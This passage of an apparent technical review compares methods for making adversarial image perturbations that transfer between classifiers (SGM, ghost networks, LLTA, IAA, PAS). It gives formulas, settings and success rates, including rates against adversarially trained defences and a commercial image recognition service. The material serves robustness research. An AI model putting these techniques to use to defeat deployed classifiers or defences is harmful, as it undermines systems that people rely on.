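SGM helps much less when the attacker takes a single step. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it improved on FGSM by between one and six points, and TI did better than SGM against three of the six other networks:

| Target | FGSM | TI | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 41.96% | 49.61% | 47.54% |
| DenseNet-201 | 37.49% | 36.87% | 43.73% |
| SE154 | 30.00% | 29.95% | 31.16% |
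| Inception v3 | 25.66% | 33.59% | 29.41% |
| Inception v4 | 21.55% | 29.05% | 25.11% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 19.90% | 20.62% | 22.63% |

With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, SGM beat both FGSM and TI against every target, and it beat FGSM by six to nine points. Wu and colleagues suggest that TI is useful in one-step attacks between dissimilar architectures but loses this advantage when the surrogate has many skip connections.

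SGM improves transfer much more when an attack takes ten steps instead of one. For attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception v3, going from one step to ten raised the success rate from 25.66% to 26.56% without SGM, and from 29.41% to 44.84% with SGM at γ = 0.5. SGM therefore seems to reduce the overfitting that makes ordinary iterative attacks transfer poorly.

A single SGM step also fooled the surrogate itself more often than FGSM did, so SGM does not simply trade success on the surrogate for success on other models. The rate rose from 71.53% to 76.90% on ResNet-152 and from 81.51% to 87.73% on DenseNet-201. Wu and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 64 and found that SGM was better except at budgets below 2. Because the loss is only roughly linear, the true gradient is the best guide only for very small steps, and the reduced gradient appears more reliable over longer ones.

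The last set of targets had gone through adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Wu and colleagues used three Inception-type networks whose training examples came partly from other models, a variant that protects well against transferred images. They ran the attacks for 20 steps. Against one of these networks, a version of Inception v3, the success rates were:

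| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.47% | 18.16% |
| MI | 24.20% | 31.79% |
| DI | 28.48% | 34.84% |
| SGM | 31.57% | 41.45% |
| TI | 45.36% | 42.76% |
| TI + SGM | 52.62% | 46.11% |

TI, which was designed for such targets, was the best single method in all six pairings of surrogate and target. SGM came second each time, and combining it with TI improved on TI alone. Wu and colleagues note that ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than DenseNet-201 against these targets, the reverse of the usual order. In their results, this holds only for attacks that include TI. DenseNet-201 remained ahead with PGD, MI, DI or SGM alone. Smoothing the gradient therefore seems to suit ResNet-152 better, and the targets' adversarial training may play no part in the reversal.

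An attacker can also craft each image against several surrogates at once. Wu and colleagues combined ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, and chose γ for each surrogate by testing it on another member of the group. Against ordinary targets, SGM alone was roughly level with DI. On Inception v4, for instance, the success rate was 82.97% with SGM, 85.04% with DI and 89.56% with both. Against the adversarially trained version of Inception v3, adding SGM to TI raised success from 75.04% to 87.65%. Averaging over surrogates already removes some of the directions that affect only one model, but the residual gradients evidently still had too much weight.

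### Whether more skip connections mean more transfer

Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly from the eight surrogates that the more skip connections a network has, the better its adversarial examples transfer, especially with SGM. They see this as a warning about the habit of deepening networks by adding such connections. The ranking of the SGM results does follow the number of modules within each of three groups (ResNets with two-layer modules, ResNets with bottleneck modules, and DenseNets).

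The pattern does not hold between groups. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 modules, but with SGM at a γ of 0.5, ResNet-34 reached 43.43% against Inception v3 and ResNet-50 only 36.71%. ResNet-34 also did better than ResNet-101, which has twice as many modules, and came within 1.5 points of ResNet-152, which has three times as many. DenseNet-121 has only eight more modules than ResNet-152 but did 12.5 points better.

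Wu and colleagues attribute DenseNet-201's better one-step results to its having about 30 times as many skip connections as ResNet-152. That figure counts the link between each pair of layers in a dense block separately. DenseNet-201 has only about twice as many of the modules where SGM applies its decay (98, compared with 50 in ResNet-152).

Using a γ of 0.5 for both families also distorts the comparison, because it is the best value for DenseNets but far from the best for ResNets. With a γ of 0.2 for ResNet-152, DenseNet-201's lead over it in attacks on Inception v3 shrinks from 20.6 points to 8.3, slightly less than its 9.5-point lead under ordinary PGD. DenseNet-201 is the better surrogate, but it does not gain more from SGM than ResNet-152 does. Across VGG19, SE154, the two Inception networks and Inception-ResNet v2, tuned SGM added 26 to 35 points for ResNet-152 and 25 to 32 for DenseNet-201.

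DenseNet's initial advantage could have several causes. In the ImageNet models that Huang and colleagues built, each module adds just 32 channels, later modules receive every earlier output in the block directly, and the version with compression halves the number of channels between blocks. ResNets have none of these features. The results also depend on the target. Against VGG19, the ordinary attacks became less successful as the ResNet surrogate got deeper, while against SE154 and Inception v3 deeper surrogates tended to do better. Wu and colleagues suspect that adversarial images transfer best between networks of similar architecture. If they are right, testing on Inception v3 favours the deeper surrogates whatever the effect of their skip connections. Isolating that effect would require training networks that match in depth, width and accuracy and differ only in how many of their modules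 have skip connections around them.

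## Randomly perturbing the skip connections

An attacker can also vary the balance between paths at random. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) multiplied the signal on every skip connection by a random number close to 1. They first posted the work in 2018, before SGM appeared, and their aim, unlike SGM's, was to get the benefit of many surrogates while training only one. An image that fools several surrogates is more likely to fool an unseen target, but training many networks takes so much computation that competition entries generally combined ten at most.

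### Eroding a trained network

They call the variants ghost networks, because the attacker never trains or stores them, and they call the random perturbation erosion. Skip connection erosion changes each residual block from z + f(z) to

λz + f(z)

The attacker draws a separate λ for each block from the uniform distribution between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ, where Λ is the erosion magnitude. The trained weights inside the modules don't change. Unlike SGM's decay factor, λ also affects the forward pass, so a ghost network can give a different prediction from the original.

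On the backward pass, each block's factor becomes λ + f′. For three blocks the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂z₃ · (λ₃ + f₃′)(λ₂ + f₂′)(λ₁ + f₁′)

and a path picks up one λ for each module it skips. The path that enters only the second module, for example, has a weight of λ₃λ₁. Since the λs are independent and average 1, every such product also averages 1. Its spread grows with the number of skip connections. A single λ has a variance of Λ²/3, so a product of m of them has a standard deviation of

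√((1 + Λ²/3)ᵐ − 1)

ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and Li and colleagues set its Λ to 0.22. The table gives the resulting path weights next to those of SGM.

| Modules on the path | Skip connections on the path | Mean weight, erosion | Standard deviation, erosion | Weight, SGM with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.0002 |
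| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00002 |

For the path that skips every module, about two thirds of the draws fall between 0.5 and 1.5. Short paths therefore vary more than long ones, but erosion doesn't give them more weight on average.

Networks without residual blocks need another method. Dropout erosion sets a random fraction Λ of the activations entering each block to zero and divides the rest by 1 − Λ, which keeps their average the same. Li and colleagues apply it throughout the network. In their preliminary tests, switching on only the dropout layers that the networks already contained did not help transfer.

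### How much erosion a network tolerates

A useful ghost network must still classify images well and differ from the other ghosts. Li and colleagues raised Λ until top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images fell by about ten points. This gave a Λ of 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101 and 0.12 for ResNet-152. The two Inception networks tolerated very little dropout, 0.006 for Inception v3 and 0.012 for Inception v4.

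Deeper ResNets need a smaller Λ because more λs multiply together. By the formula above, the product of the λs along the path that skips every module has a standard deviation of 0.54 in ResNet-50, 0.57 in ResNet-101 (33 blocks) and 0.52 in ResNet-152 (50 blocks). These values are nearly equal, although Li and colleagues chose each Λ only by its effect on accuracy. Accuracy seems to depend much more on the accumulated spread than on the perturbation at any one block.

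To measure diversity, they compared three ghosts of one ResNet-50 with three independently trained ResNet-50s. For each pair of networks they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the output probabilities, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The ghosts' outputs differed from one another about as much as those of the independently trained networks, or more. Some of this difference is probably just error, because a network that has lost ten points of accuracy makes additional mistakes, and two such networks will often make different ones.

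### A new variant at every step

Attacks on several surrogates usually combine their outputs at each step, so ten networks take ten times as much computation as one. Li and colleagues instead attack a single new ghost at each step, which they call a longitudinal ensemble. This takes about as much computation as attacking the original network, since drawing new λs adds almost none.

The averaging then happens over the steps of the attack. With a budget of 8 and ten steps of size 1, a pixel moves the full 8 only if nearly all the steps push it the same way. Where different ghosts push it in opposite directions, the steps partly cancel.

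Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine of their networks classified correctly. The success rates are low because the perturbation budget of 8 was half the usual one and three of the nine networks were adversarially trained. The rates below are averages over the eight networks other than the surrogate, with and without momentum (MI).

| Experiment | Surrogates | ResNet-50, I-FGSM | ResNet-50, MI | Inception v3, I-FGSM | Relative cost |
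|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The original network | 16.3% | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1 |
| S2 | One ghost for the whole attack | 8.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 1 |
| S3 | Ten ghosts, one at each step | 23.4% | 39.4% | 6.3% | 1 |
| S4 | The same ten ghosts together at every step | 28.8% | 44.5% | 6.3% | 10 |
| S5 | Ten new ghosts together at every step | 35.9% | 50.6% | 12.3% | 10 |

A single eroded ResNet-50 transfers about half as well as the intact one. Using ten of them in turn gives better transfer than the intact network for the same compute, so the gain comes from combining variants rather than from perturbing the skip connections. S5 uses the same compute as S4 but transfers better because it uses a hundred ghosts instead of ten. It looks odd that S5 reached 60.1% with ResNet-152 under I-FGSM, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both reached 35.9%.

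In relative terms, going from S1 to S3 raised I-FGSM's rate by 26% to 44% for the four surrogates with skip connection erosion, and by 19% and 37% for the two Inception networks, which had dropout erosion. The ranges overlap, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on perturbing skip connections in particular.

### Ghosts against separately trained networks

Li and colleagues also asked whether ghosts could replace real additional networks, using the three ResNet-50s from the diversity test. Except for the first row, every attack in this table processes three networks per step:

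| Surrogates | I-FGSM | MI |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 25.5% | 37.2% |
| Three trained networks | 33.6% | 46.8% |
| Three fixed ghosts of one network | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| One fixed ghost of each of three networks | 26.3% | 40.8% |
| 30 ghosts of one network | 38.3% | 52.5% |
| 30 ghosts of three networks | 41.1% | 54.3% |

These averages are higher than those for S1 to S5 because they cover all nine networks, including the surrogate. If the I-FGSM images fool the surrogate almost every time, they fool the other eight networks on average about 25% of the time when made with three trained networks, and 31% when made with 30 ghost networks derived from one trained network.

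An individual ghost network contributes less to an attack than a trained network. With momentum, attacking three fixed ghosts worked no better than attacking the single network they came from. The attack with 30 ghosts beats the one with three trained networks because it uses more networks, and Li and colleagues conclude that the number of different networks matters, while training them independently is less necessary. However, the three trained networks shared an architecture, and an ensemble of different architectures would have been harder to beat.

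Ghost networks also improved attacks that already combined different architectures. Li and colleagues attacked five of their six normally trained networks together and tested on the sixth. Adding ghost networks to I-FGSM raised the success rate from 71.08% to 80.22% against ResNet-50, and from 50.86% to 67.84% against Inception v4.

They then reran Dong and colleagues' winning attack from the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial competition with and without ghosts. The attack used momentum and eight surrogates. Ghosts raised its average success against the top three defence submissions from 33.57% to 39.59%. The gains were about nine and eight points against two of the defences, but only 1.2 points against the third, by the team TsAIL. Five of the eight surrogates were Inception networks without residual blocks, so this result tests dropout erosion at least as much as skip connection erosion.

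### What separates erosion from gradient decay

Unlike SGM, erosion barely changes the residual gradient's weight relative to the skip gradient on average. Dividing λ + f′ by λ gives 1 + f′/λ, so this relative weight is 1/λ. With Λ at 0.22, it ranges from 0.82 to 1.28 and averages 1.02, whereas SGM's best setting for ResNets reduces it to 0.2.

Random path weights on their own would not explain the gain either. If the attacker eroded only the backward pass, the average over many variants would be exactly the ordinary gradient, because each factor λ + f′ averages 1 + f′ and the draws are independent. The gain could instead come from the forward pass, where every ghost processes the image a little differently and so has different f′ matrices, or from the sign function, which an attacker using one ghost per step applies before any averaging. In S4 the attacker combined ten ghosts before taking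 the sign and still did much better than with the original ResNet-50, which favours the forward pass as the explanation. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* offers a different account, in which both kinds of erosion weaken the interactions between changes to different pixels.

Li and colleagues did not try the obvious control of multiplying the residual module by the random number and leaving the skip connection alone, but left this to future work. Without that control, their results cannot show whether skip connections are a better place for random perturbation than any other part of the network.

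Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, came close to running this control. They ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 while setting a new random 5% of the parameters in chosen layers to zero each time. The average success rate over 16 networks was 72.1% when they pruned only the normalisation layers and 65.1% when they pruned only the convolutional layers. Almost all of these layers lie inside the residual modules. Pruning only the final classifier layer, which is outside them, gave 41.1%, about the same as the 42.0% of a baseline that used randomly resized images without pruning. Random variation inside the modules can therefore greatly improve transfer.

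This is still an imperfect control, because it perturbs thousands of parameters instead of one number per block. It may also include some decay, because the method as written does not scale up the surviving parameters to compensate. A ResNet-50 module has three normalisation layers in a row, and losing 5% of the scaling in each would by itself weaken the module's gradient by about 14% on average.

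In the same test, ghost networks reached only 29.7%, well below the baseline. Su and colleagues argue that ghosts of a residual network vary too little because only their skip connections change. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review also blames limited diversity for the weak results of such methods. But *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) found that ghosts improved targeted attacks from ResNet-50. Adding them to a combination of momentum, translation invariance and input diversity raised success from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception v3. The tests differ in their implementations, targets and baselines, so it remains unclear how much ghosts help targeted attacks. For example, Su and colleagues' baselines averaged five gradients at each step, while their ghost attack used one new ghost per step and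 ran for more steps.

### Ghost networks and SGM from the same surrogate

In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) compared erosion and decay directly. They crafted images on one ResNet-50 with 50 steps of I-FGSM and a budget of about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The first target was another ResNet-50 with different weights.

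| Target | I-FGSM | With ghost networks | With SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.81% | 67.02% | 66.36% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.29% | 46.74% | 51.60% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.43% | 32.57% | 39.05% |
| MNASNet | 22.52% | 31.12% | 45.60% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.77% | 17.68% | 30.69% |

Ghost networks and SGM perform equally well when the target has the same architecture as the surrogate. SGM does much better on MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0, which were designed for mobile devices. When Gubri and colleagues limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, ghost networks did better on the first three targets (78.84% against 65.64% on ResNet-50), but SGM still led by two to three points on the two mobile networks.

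Perhaps ghosts mainly approximate retrained copies of the same architecture, while SGM suppresses directions specific to that architecture. Five targets are too few to establish this, but the pattern fits how the methods work, since every ghost keeps the surrogate's modules and roughly its usual balance between the two branches.

Gubri and colleagues' results also qualify the claim that independent training is less necessary. Their own method trains a network with added noise and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, saving several sets of weights along the way. Attacking these in turn, without erosion, succeeded on 78.71% of images against ResNet-50 and 61.49% against DenseNet-121, much higher rates than attacking ghosts of a single network achieved. Eroding the saved networks as well raised the rates to 87.33% and 71.67%. Training evidently provides useful variation that erosion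 does not.

### Random decay factors

*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces LLTA, which extends SGM's decay by giving each residual layer its own decay factor and changing the factors at random. Like SGM, it does not change the forward pass.

At each step of the attack, LLTA sets all the factors to 0.5 and searches for values that make the gradient at the image smaller. Fang and colleagues expect a smaller gradient to go with a flatter, more linear loss, which they associate with better transfer. The method then makes 30 copies of the chosen factors and adds random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every factor in each copy. It pairs each copy with a version of the image that may be randomly resized and padded.

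The last stage is based on meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts well to new ones. Here, each task is a pair of image and factors. LLTA averages the gradients of some of the first 20 tasks and uses the average to take a temporary step the size of the full budget. It then computes the gradients of the other ten tasks at the displaced image. After five rounds of this, it returns to the starting point and takes one small step along the sum of the two average gradients.

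With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16, LLTA fooled 11 normally trained targets on 86.67% of images on average. LinBP reached 79.36%, SGM 77.18% and plain I-FGSM 55.55%. Fang and colleagues also tested 100 images on Google's commercial image recognition service and counted an attack as successful if the original top label disappeared from the results. LLTA succeeded on 42%, LinBP on 37% and SGM on 22%.

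The comparison gives LLTA an advantage, because LLTA already includes input diversity and computes at least 50 gradients per step, while SGM computes one. SGM rose to 88.31% with momentum and input diversity added, compared with 92.24% for LLTA with momentum.

Fang and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. These are the ResNet-50 results that bear on decay and randomness:

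| Version | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.67% | 46.18% |
| Random factors centred on 0.5, no search | 80.38% | 34.90% |
| Factors from the search, no randomness | 71.07% | 38.35% |
| No decay factors at all | 57.95% | 28.48% |

On normally trained targets, decay without randomness adds 13 points over the version with no decay factors, and randomness adds nearly 16 more. But the experiment does not cleanly separate the two effects, because no version uses random factors that average 1. Such a version would show what randomness achieves when the residual gradient keeps its full weight.

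The version without randomness is also a weak example of decay. SGM with input diversity, which used one factor for the whole network, scored eight points higher on the same targets, at 79.46%. The search may have chosen poor factors, and the noise may have partly made up for them. As with backward-only erosion, independent noise that averages zero leaves the average gradient at a given image unchanged. The noise can still affect the attack through the sign function, or through the temporary step, which moves the image to a different place for each sample. It could also change the amount of decay. If LLTA clips the noisy factors to the range from 0 to 1 that Fang and colleagues define, a factor that starts near 0 will end up larger on average.

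Giving layers separate factors helped less. A single factor for the whole network gave 83.39%, four factors gave 84.83%, and one for each residual layer gave 86.56%.

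## Choosing the weight of each path by optimisation

SGM applies one decay factor to every residual module. Fang and colleagues gained only about three points by giving each residual layer its own random factor. An attacker can instead search for the best set of factors, but the search needs a score that predicts transfer without using the target. Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) scores the surrogate's gradients by how directly they lead away from the distribution of real images. Backpropagation Path Search (PAS) scores each set of factors by how often a quick attack fools one other network.

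With separate factors, block i multiplies the gradient by 1 + γᵢfᵢ′, and the weight of a path is the product of the factors of the modules it enters. Under SGM, two paths of the same length always have the same weight. With separate factors, their weights can differ, and a longer path can outweigh a shorter one. For example, if the factors in a three-block network are 1, 0.8 and 0.1, counting from the image, the path through the first two modules has a weight of 0.8, while the path through the third alone has a weight of 0.1. The optimisation can therefore give more weight to particular blocks as well as to short paths.

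### Scoring a gradient against the data distribution

Zhu, Sun and Li (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, first observed that some images fool several models when a little random noise is added. Adversarial examples made from these images also transfer much better than others, even when the attacker changes the surrogate. They hypothesised that such images lie in regions where real images are rare, so models have had little training there. If so, an attack should transfer well if it pushes an image towards a region where images of its class are rare.

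They call a push of this kind an intrinsic attack, because it depends on the data and not on any model. Let p_D(x | y) be the density of real images of class y around image x, which is high for typical images and low for unusual ones. The gradient of its logarithm points towards more typical images, so its negative points towards rarer ones. The alignment between the adversarial attack and the intrinsic attack (AAI) is

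AAI = E[ (∇ₓℓ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂) · (−∇ₓ log p_D(x | y)) ]

where E is the average over real images and their labels. The first factor is the attack direction scaled to length 1, so a surrogate can't raise its score just by having larger gradients. The second factor keeps its length, which gives more influence to images around which the density changes steeply. Wang and colleagues, who use AAI in a proof about SGM, print the formula without the minus sign. That must be a slip if ℓ is the loss that the attack increases, because a high score would then mean that the attack makes images more typical.

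For example, if a class of two-pixel images is scattered around its average image in a standard bell curve, an attack that pushes every image directly away from the average has an AAI of about 1.25, the highest possible. An attack that pushes every image in the same direction has an AAI of zero, because it moves as many images towards the average as away from it.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so an attacker can't compute the score in this form. Integration by parts removes the unknown gradient:

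AAI = E[ vᵀ ∇ₓ( v · ∇ₓℓ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂ ) ] + C

Here v is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution. C depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect which version of the surrogate scores highest. The remaining term measures how much the attack directions spread apart between an image and its neighbours. In the two-pixel example, directions that all lead away from the centre spread apart, while parallel ones don't. The random vector saves computation, because an exact calculation would need a separate derivative for each of the roughly 150,000 pixel values. The attacker needs only the surrogate and some labelled images, not a second network.

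### How Intrinsic Adversarial Attack changes the surrogate

IAA raises AAI by smoothing the activation functions of a normally trained surrogate and reducing the influence of its later layers. According to *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2023), IAA tunes both the residual modules and the activations by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to choose the next settings to try. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* describes the whole step as fine-tuning, after which the attacker crafts images on the altered network.

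IAA uses SoftPlus activations, whose basic form is log(1 + eᶻ). The curve follows a ReLU closely for large positive or negative inputs but bends gradually around zero. SoftPlus passes back some gradient even when its input is negative, where a ReLU passes back none. It also suits the calculation of AAI, which uses second derivatives. A ReLU is straight on both sides of zero, so its second derivative does not reflect how close a unit is to switching on or off.

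IAA gives less influence to the blocks nearest the classifier. Wu and colleagues' experiments cutting paths in ResNet-18 suggested the same pattern, but they tested only modules near the output. IAA instead relied on a score that does not measure attack success on any other model.

### A skip connection inside each convolution

PAS gives weights to the convolutions as well as the residual modules. An ordinary convolution has no skip connection to favour, so Xu and colleagues introduced SkipConv, which splits the convolution's kernel k (its array of learned weights) into two parts:

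k = s + (k − s)

The skip kernel s is fixed. For every pair of input and output channels, it has a 1 at the centre and zeros elsewhere. Convolving with s therefore adds up all the input channels at each position and sends the same sum to every output channel. In the forward pass, the two parts add up to the original convolution, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, PAS multiplies the gradient through k − s by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The gradient then behaves as if the kernel were

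s + γ(k − s) = γk + (1 − γ)s

With γ at 1 this is the trained kernel, and with γ at 0 it is only the channel sum.

SkipConv's skip kernel works differently from a real skip connection, although SkipConv resembles a residual block in form. In a ResNet, the skip connection usually copies each input channel to the same output channel, and the network was trained with that copy in place. The skip kernel instead sums the channels, which the network was never trained to use. When the gradient goes back through s, every input channel at a given position receives the same value, so the differences between channels disappear.

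Even mild decay can also change a convolution's gradient greatly, because trained kernels usually contain values much smaller than 1. If a central weight is −0.05 and γ is 0.9, the backward pass uses 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 = 0.055, which has the opposite sign. The same γ on a residual module only shrinks its gradient by a tenth, so the factors for convolutions and residual modules are not on the same scale.

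PAS also lets some gradient back through ReLUs that the forward pass had switched off, as LinBP does. PAS sets the amount with a formula based on how many units are active.

### Scoring paths on VGG19

To score a set of factors, PAS takes a single step of size ε on each of 256 images, using the sign of the reweighted gradient, and counts how many of the resulting images VGG19 misclassifies. Bayesian optimisation then selects the next set. The search runs for 2,000 trials, and Hyperband sets how much computation each trial gets. The attacker keeps the best set of factors and uses it for a full iterative attack on every other target.

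The search takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. The attacker runs it only once for each surrogate, so for 5,000 images it takes about four times as much computation as the attack.

A single step on a few hundred images gives a rough score. Under the significance test that Xu and colleagues use, the success rates of two sets of factors may have to differ by as much as nine points for 256 images to separate them reliably. The test treats the two results as independent samples, so it probably understates the precision of comparisons on the same images. Xu and colleagues also found that 200 to 300 images were usually enough to correctly rank two paths whose true success rates differed by five points. The ranking also tended to be the same whether the attack took one step or ten.

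### Comparison with SGM

The table gives success rates for images crafted on ResNet-152. Xu and colleagues took the results for the other methods from published papers instead of rerunning them.

| Attack | DenseNet-201 | SE154 | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 51.00% | 26.32% | 23.50% | 18.72% | 12.20% |
| SGM | 82.76% | 61.90% | 53.16% | 43.30% | 31.57% |
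| IAA | 95.06% | 82.46% | 76.34% | 58.34% | 43.28% |
| PAS | 96.76% | 84.98% | 83.82% | 77.18% | 59.34% |

The copied figures are not perfectly consistent. Wu and colleagues reported 57.22% for SGM against Inception v3, four points higher than the figure here. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but even using their figure, IAA would still lead SGM by 19 points on this target.

PAS's lead over IAA depends more on the setting. Across five normally trained convolutional targets (the four in the table and Inception v4), PAS averaged 84.3% from ResNet-152, compared with 76.6% for IAA. From DenseNet-201 the averages were 90.4% and 87.2%. PAS also transferred unusually well to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, fooling it with 50.26% of images crafted on ResNet-152, compared with 11.72% for SGM. The search evidently found more than a way to fool plain convolutional networks like VGG19.

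Unlike SGM, PAS has the advantage of a second network, VGG19. To test whether this explains its success, Xu and colleagues compared PAS with attacks that craft each image on ResNet-152 and VGG19 together. The basic ensemble attack reached only 27.56% against Inception v3, while SVRE, which reduces the conflict between the two networks' gradients, reached 43.46%. VGG19 is therefore much more useful for choosing factors than as an extra surrogate. A fairer comparison would have added SGM to the ensemble attacks, since neither reweights the paths within ResNet-152.

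### Where the gains come from

A second set of experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and changed one part of PAS at a time. The rates are averages over the targets in each group.

| Version of PAS | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full search, scored on VGG19 | 90.43% | 66.63% |
| Search over residual modules only | 57.36% | 23.80% |
| Search over convolutions only | 76.16% | 38.33% |
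| Random factors | 33.34% | 20.30% |
| Full search, scored on ResNet-50 | 87.81% | 60.52% |
| Full search, scored on Inception v3 | 91.05% | 63.93% |
| Full search, scored on ResNet-18 | 93.10% | 66.97% |
| Full search, scored on DenseNet-121 | 94.04% | 72.53% |

The result for ResNet-50 weakens the objection about the extra network. When PAS scored the factors on the surrogate itself, it needed no second model and lost less than three points on normally trained targets. This is surprising because almost any iterative attack fools its own surrogate, but a single-step attack leaves more room to improve. SGM had also made one-step attacks more successful on both the surrogate and other networks. Factors that keep the gradient reliable over one long step may also help it transfer. Some of the other scores may be slightly too high, since Inception v3 is also a target and DenseNet-121 closely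 resembles another target, DenseNet-201.

The search over residual modules alone is the closest test of whether SGM's single γ is a poor choice. SGM averaged 25.8% in another of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, with the same surrogate and the same three adversarially trained targets, while separate factors for each residual module averaged 23.80%. The two figures come from different experiments, but the full version of PAS scored almost the same in both (67.0% and 66.6%), so the conditions were probably similar. Choosing a factor for each module apparently gave no large gain over using one factor for all of them, which fits the small difference that Fang and colleagues found.

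Most of PAS's advantage must then come from its other changes. Searching over the convolutions alone worked much better than searching over the residual modules alone. One possible reason is that there are more settings to search, since ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions but only 16 residual modules. Another is that the channel sum itself helps, perhaps by removing details specific to the surrogate's channels. A control that applied one fixed γ to every SkipConv would help separate these explanations.

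No version in the table isolates the effect of the activations, but other work suggests that they matter a lot. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, proposed BPA, which smooths the gradients through ReLUs and max-pooling layers without reweighting the residual modules. PGD attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 35.36% of images with BPA, 23.68% with SGM and 16.34% with neither. IAA also smooths its activations, so its lead over SGM may owe as much to smoothing as to the reduced influence of later layers.

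An attacker can clearly build a much better backward pass from the same trained network than the one SGM gets with uniform decay. There is much weaker evidence that an attacker can do much better just by weighting the residual modules differently.

### The factors that the search chose

Xu and colleagues plotted the chosen factors against depth for several surrogates. The last layers often had much smaller factors than the rest. In the middle of the network the factors varied irregularly, with some modules keeping most of their gradient and others little. The search never gave several neighbouring layers very small factors, which they attribute to the need to preserve information.

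The irregular pattern in the middle may be partly noise. ResNet-152 has 50 residual modules and about 150 convolutions, so the search had to set around 200 factors using 2,000 rough scores. Many combinations probably work about equally well, and a second search might produce a different one. Repeating the search from different random starts would show which modules consistently receive small factors.

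The small factors near the output are easier to believe, because IAA, which optimises a different score, also reduced the weight of later layers. But their effect depends on the kind of layer. In a residual module, a small γ shifts weight to paths that skip the module, as in SGM. In a convolution, it replaces much of the learned kernel with the channel sum, and the gradient still passes through the same number of layers.

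Xu and colleagues also used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a series of images leading to the original, to make heat maps of the pixels that most influence the surrogate's prediction. With the searched factors, the maps concentrated more on the object and less on the background. The forward pass had not changed, so the surrogate still used the same evidence to classify the image. The maps changed because the gradient did, and they suggest that the altered gradient directs more of the attack at the object, which other networks also have to recognise.

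## How much the method adds to newer attacks and against defended models

An attacker can add SGM to almost any other gradient attack, so its value today depends mainly on whether it still improves attacks that are already strong. SGM's own developers ran the largest set of tests. In the paper that extended SGM beyond ResNets, Yisen Wang and colleagues combined it with 35 attacks, most of them newer than the 2020 experiments of Wu and colleagues. The main outside test is the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues. Both groups found that SGM often adds 10 to 15 percentage points to an attack's success rate against ordinary networks, but very little against adversarially trained ones.

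### Newer attacks from a single ResNet-50

Yisen Wang's group crafted adversarial images on ResNet-50 in ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16. They set γ to 0.6 and repeated each attack five times.

The newer attacks differ in how they make adversarial examples transferable. SIA cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently before computing the gradient. BSR shuffles and rotates the blocks, and AITL uses a trained network to pick the transformations for each image. MFAA uses gradients from several layers to find the features that matter most, then disturbs them. RFA uses a surrogate that has had mild adversarial training.

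The table gives success rates against SE154, a convolutional network, and ConViT-B, a vision transformer. The fourth column shows how much SGM reduced the number of images that failed to fool SE154.

| Attack | SE154 | SE154 with SGM | Fewer failures | ConViT-B | ConViT-B with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 45.45% | 57.10% | 21% | 10.40% | 16.11% |
| DI | 49.77% | 65.40% | 31% | 9.19% | 17.13% |
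| SIA | 57.24% | 72.44% | 36% | 6.63% | 12.40% |
| MFAA | 67.88% | 77.91% | 31% | 10.14% | 15.04% |
| RFA | 75.16% | 83.47% | 33% | 36.82% | 51.37% |
| BSR | 81.56% | 90.67% | 49% | 14.35% | 26.44% |
| AITL | 89.28% | 93.79% | 42% | 39.18% | 52.16% |

SGM adds fewer percentage points to the success rates of the strongest attacks, but only because those attacks already fail on fewer images. It eliminates a larger share of the remaining failures for BSR and AITL than for MI, so the newer attacks have not made it redundant.

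Altering the backward pass does not always improve an attack. MUP, a comparison method that masks the surrogate's least important parameters, raised SIA's success rate against SE154 by only half a point, to 57.72%. It lowered the success rate of GI, a momentum attack, from 53.19% to 50.26%, while SGM raised it to 66.18%.

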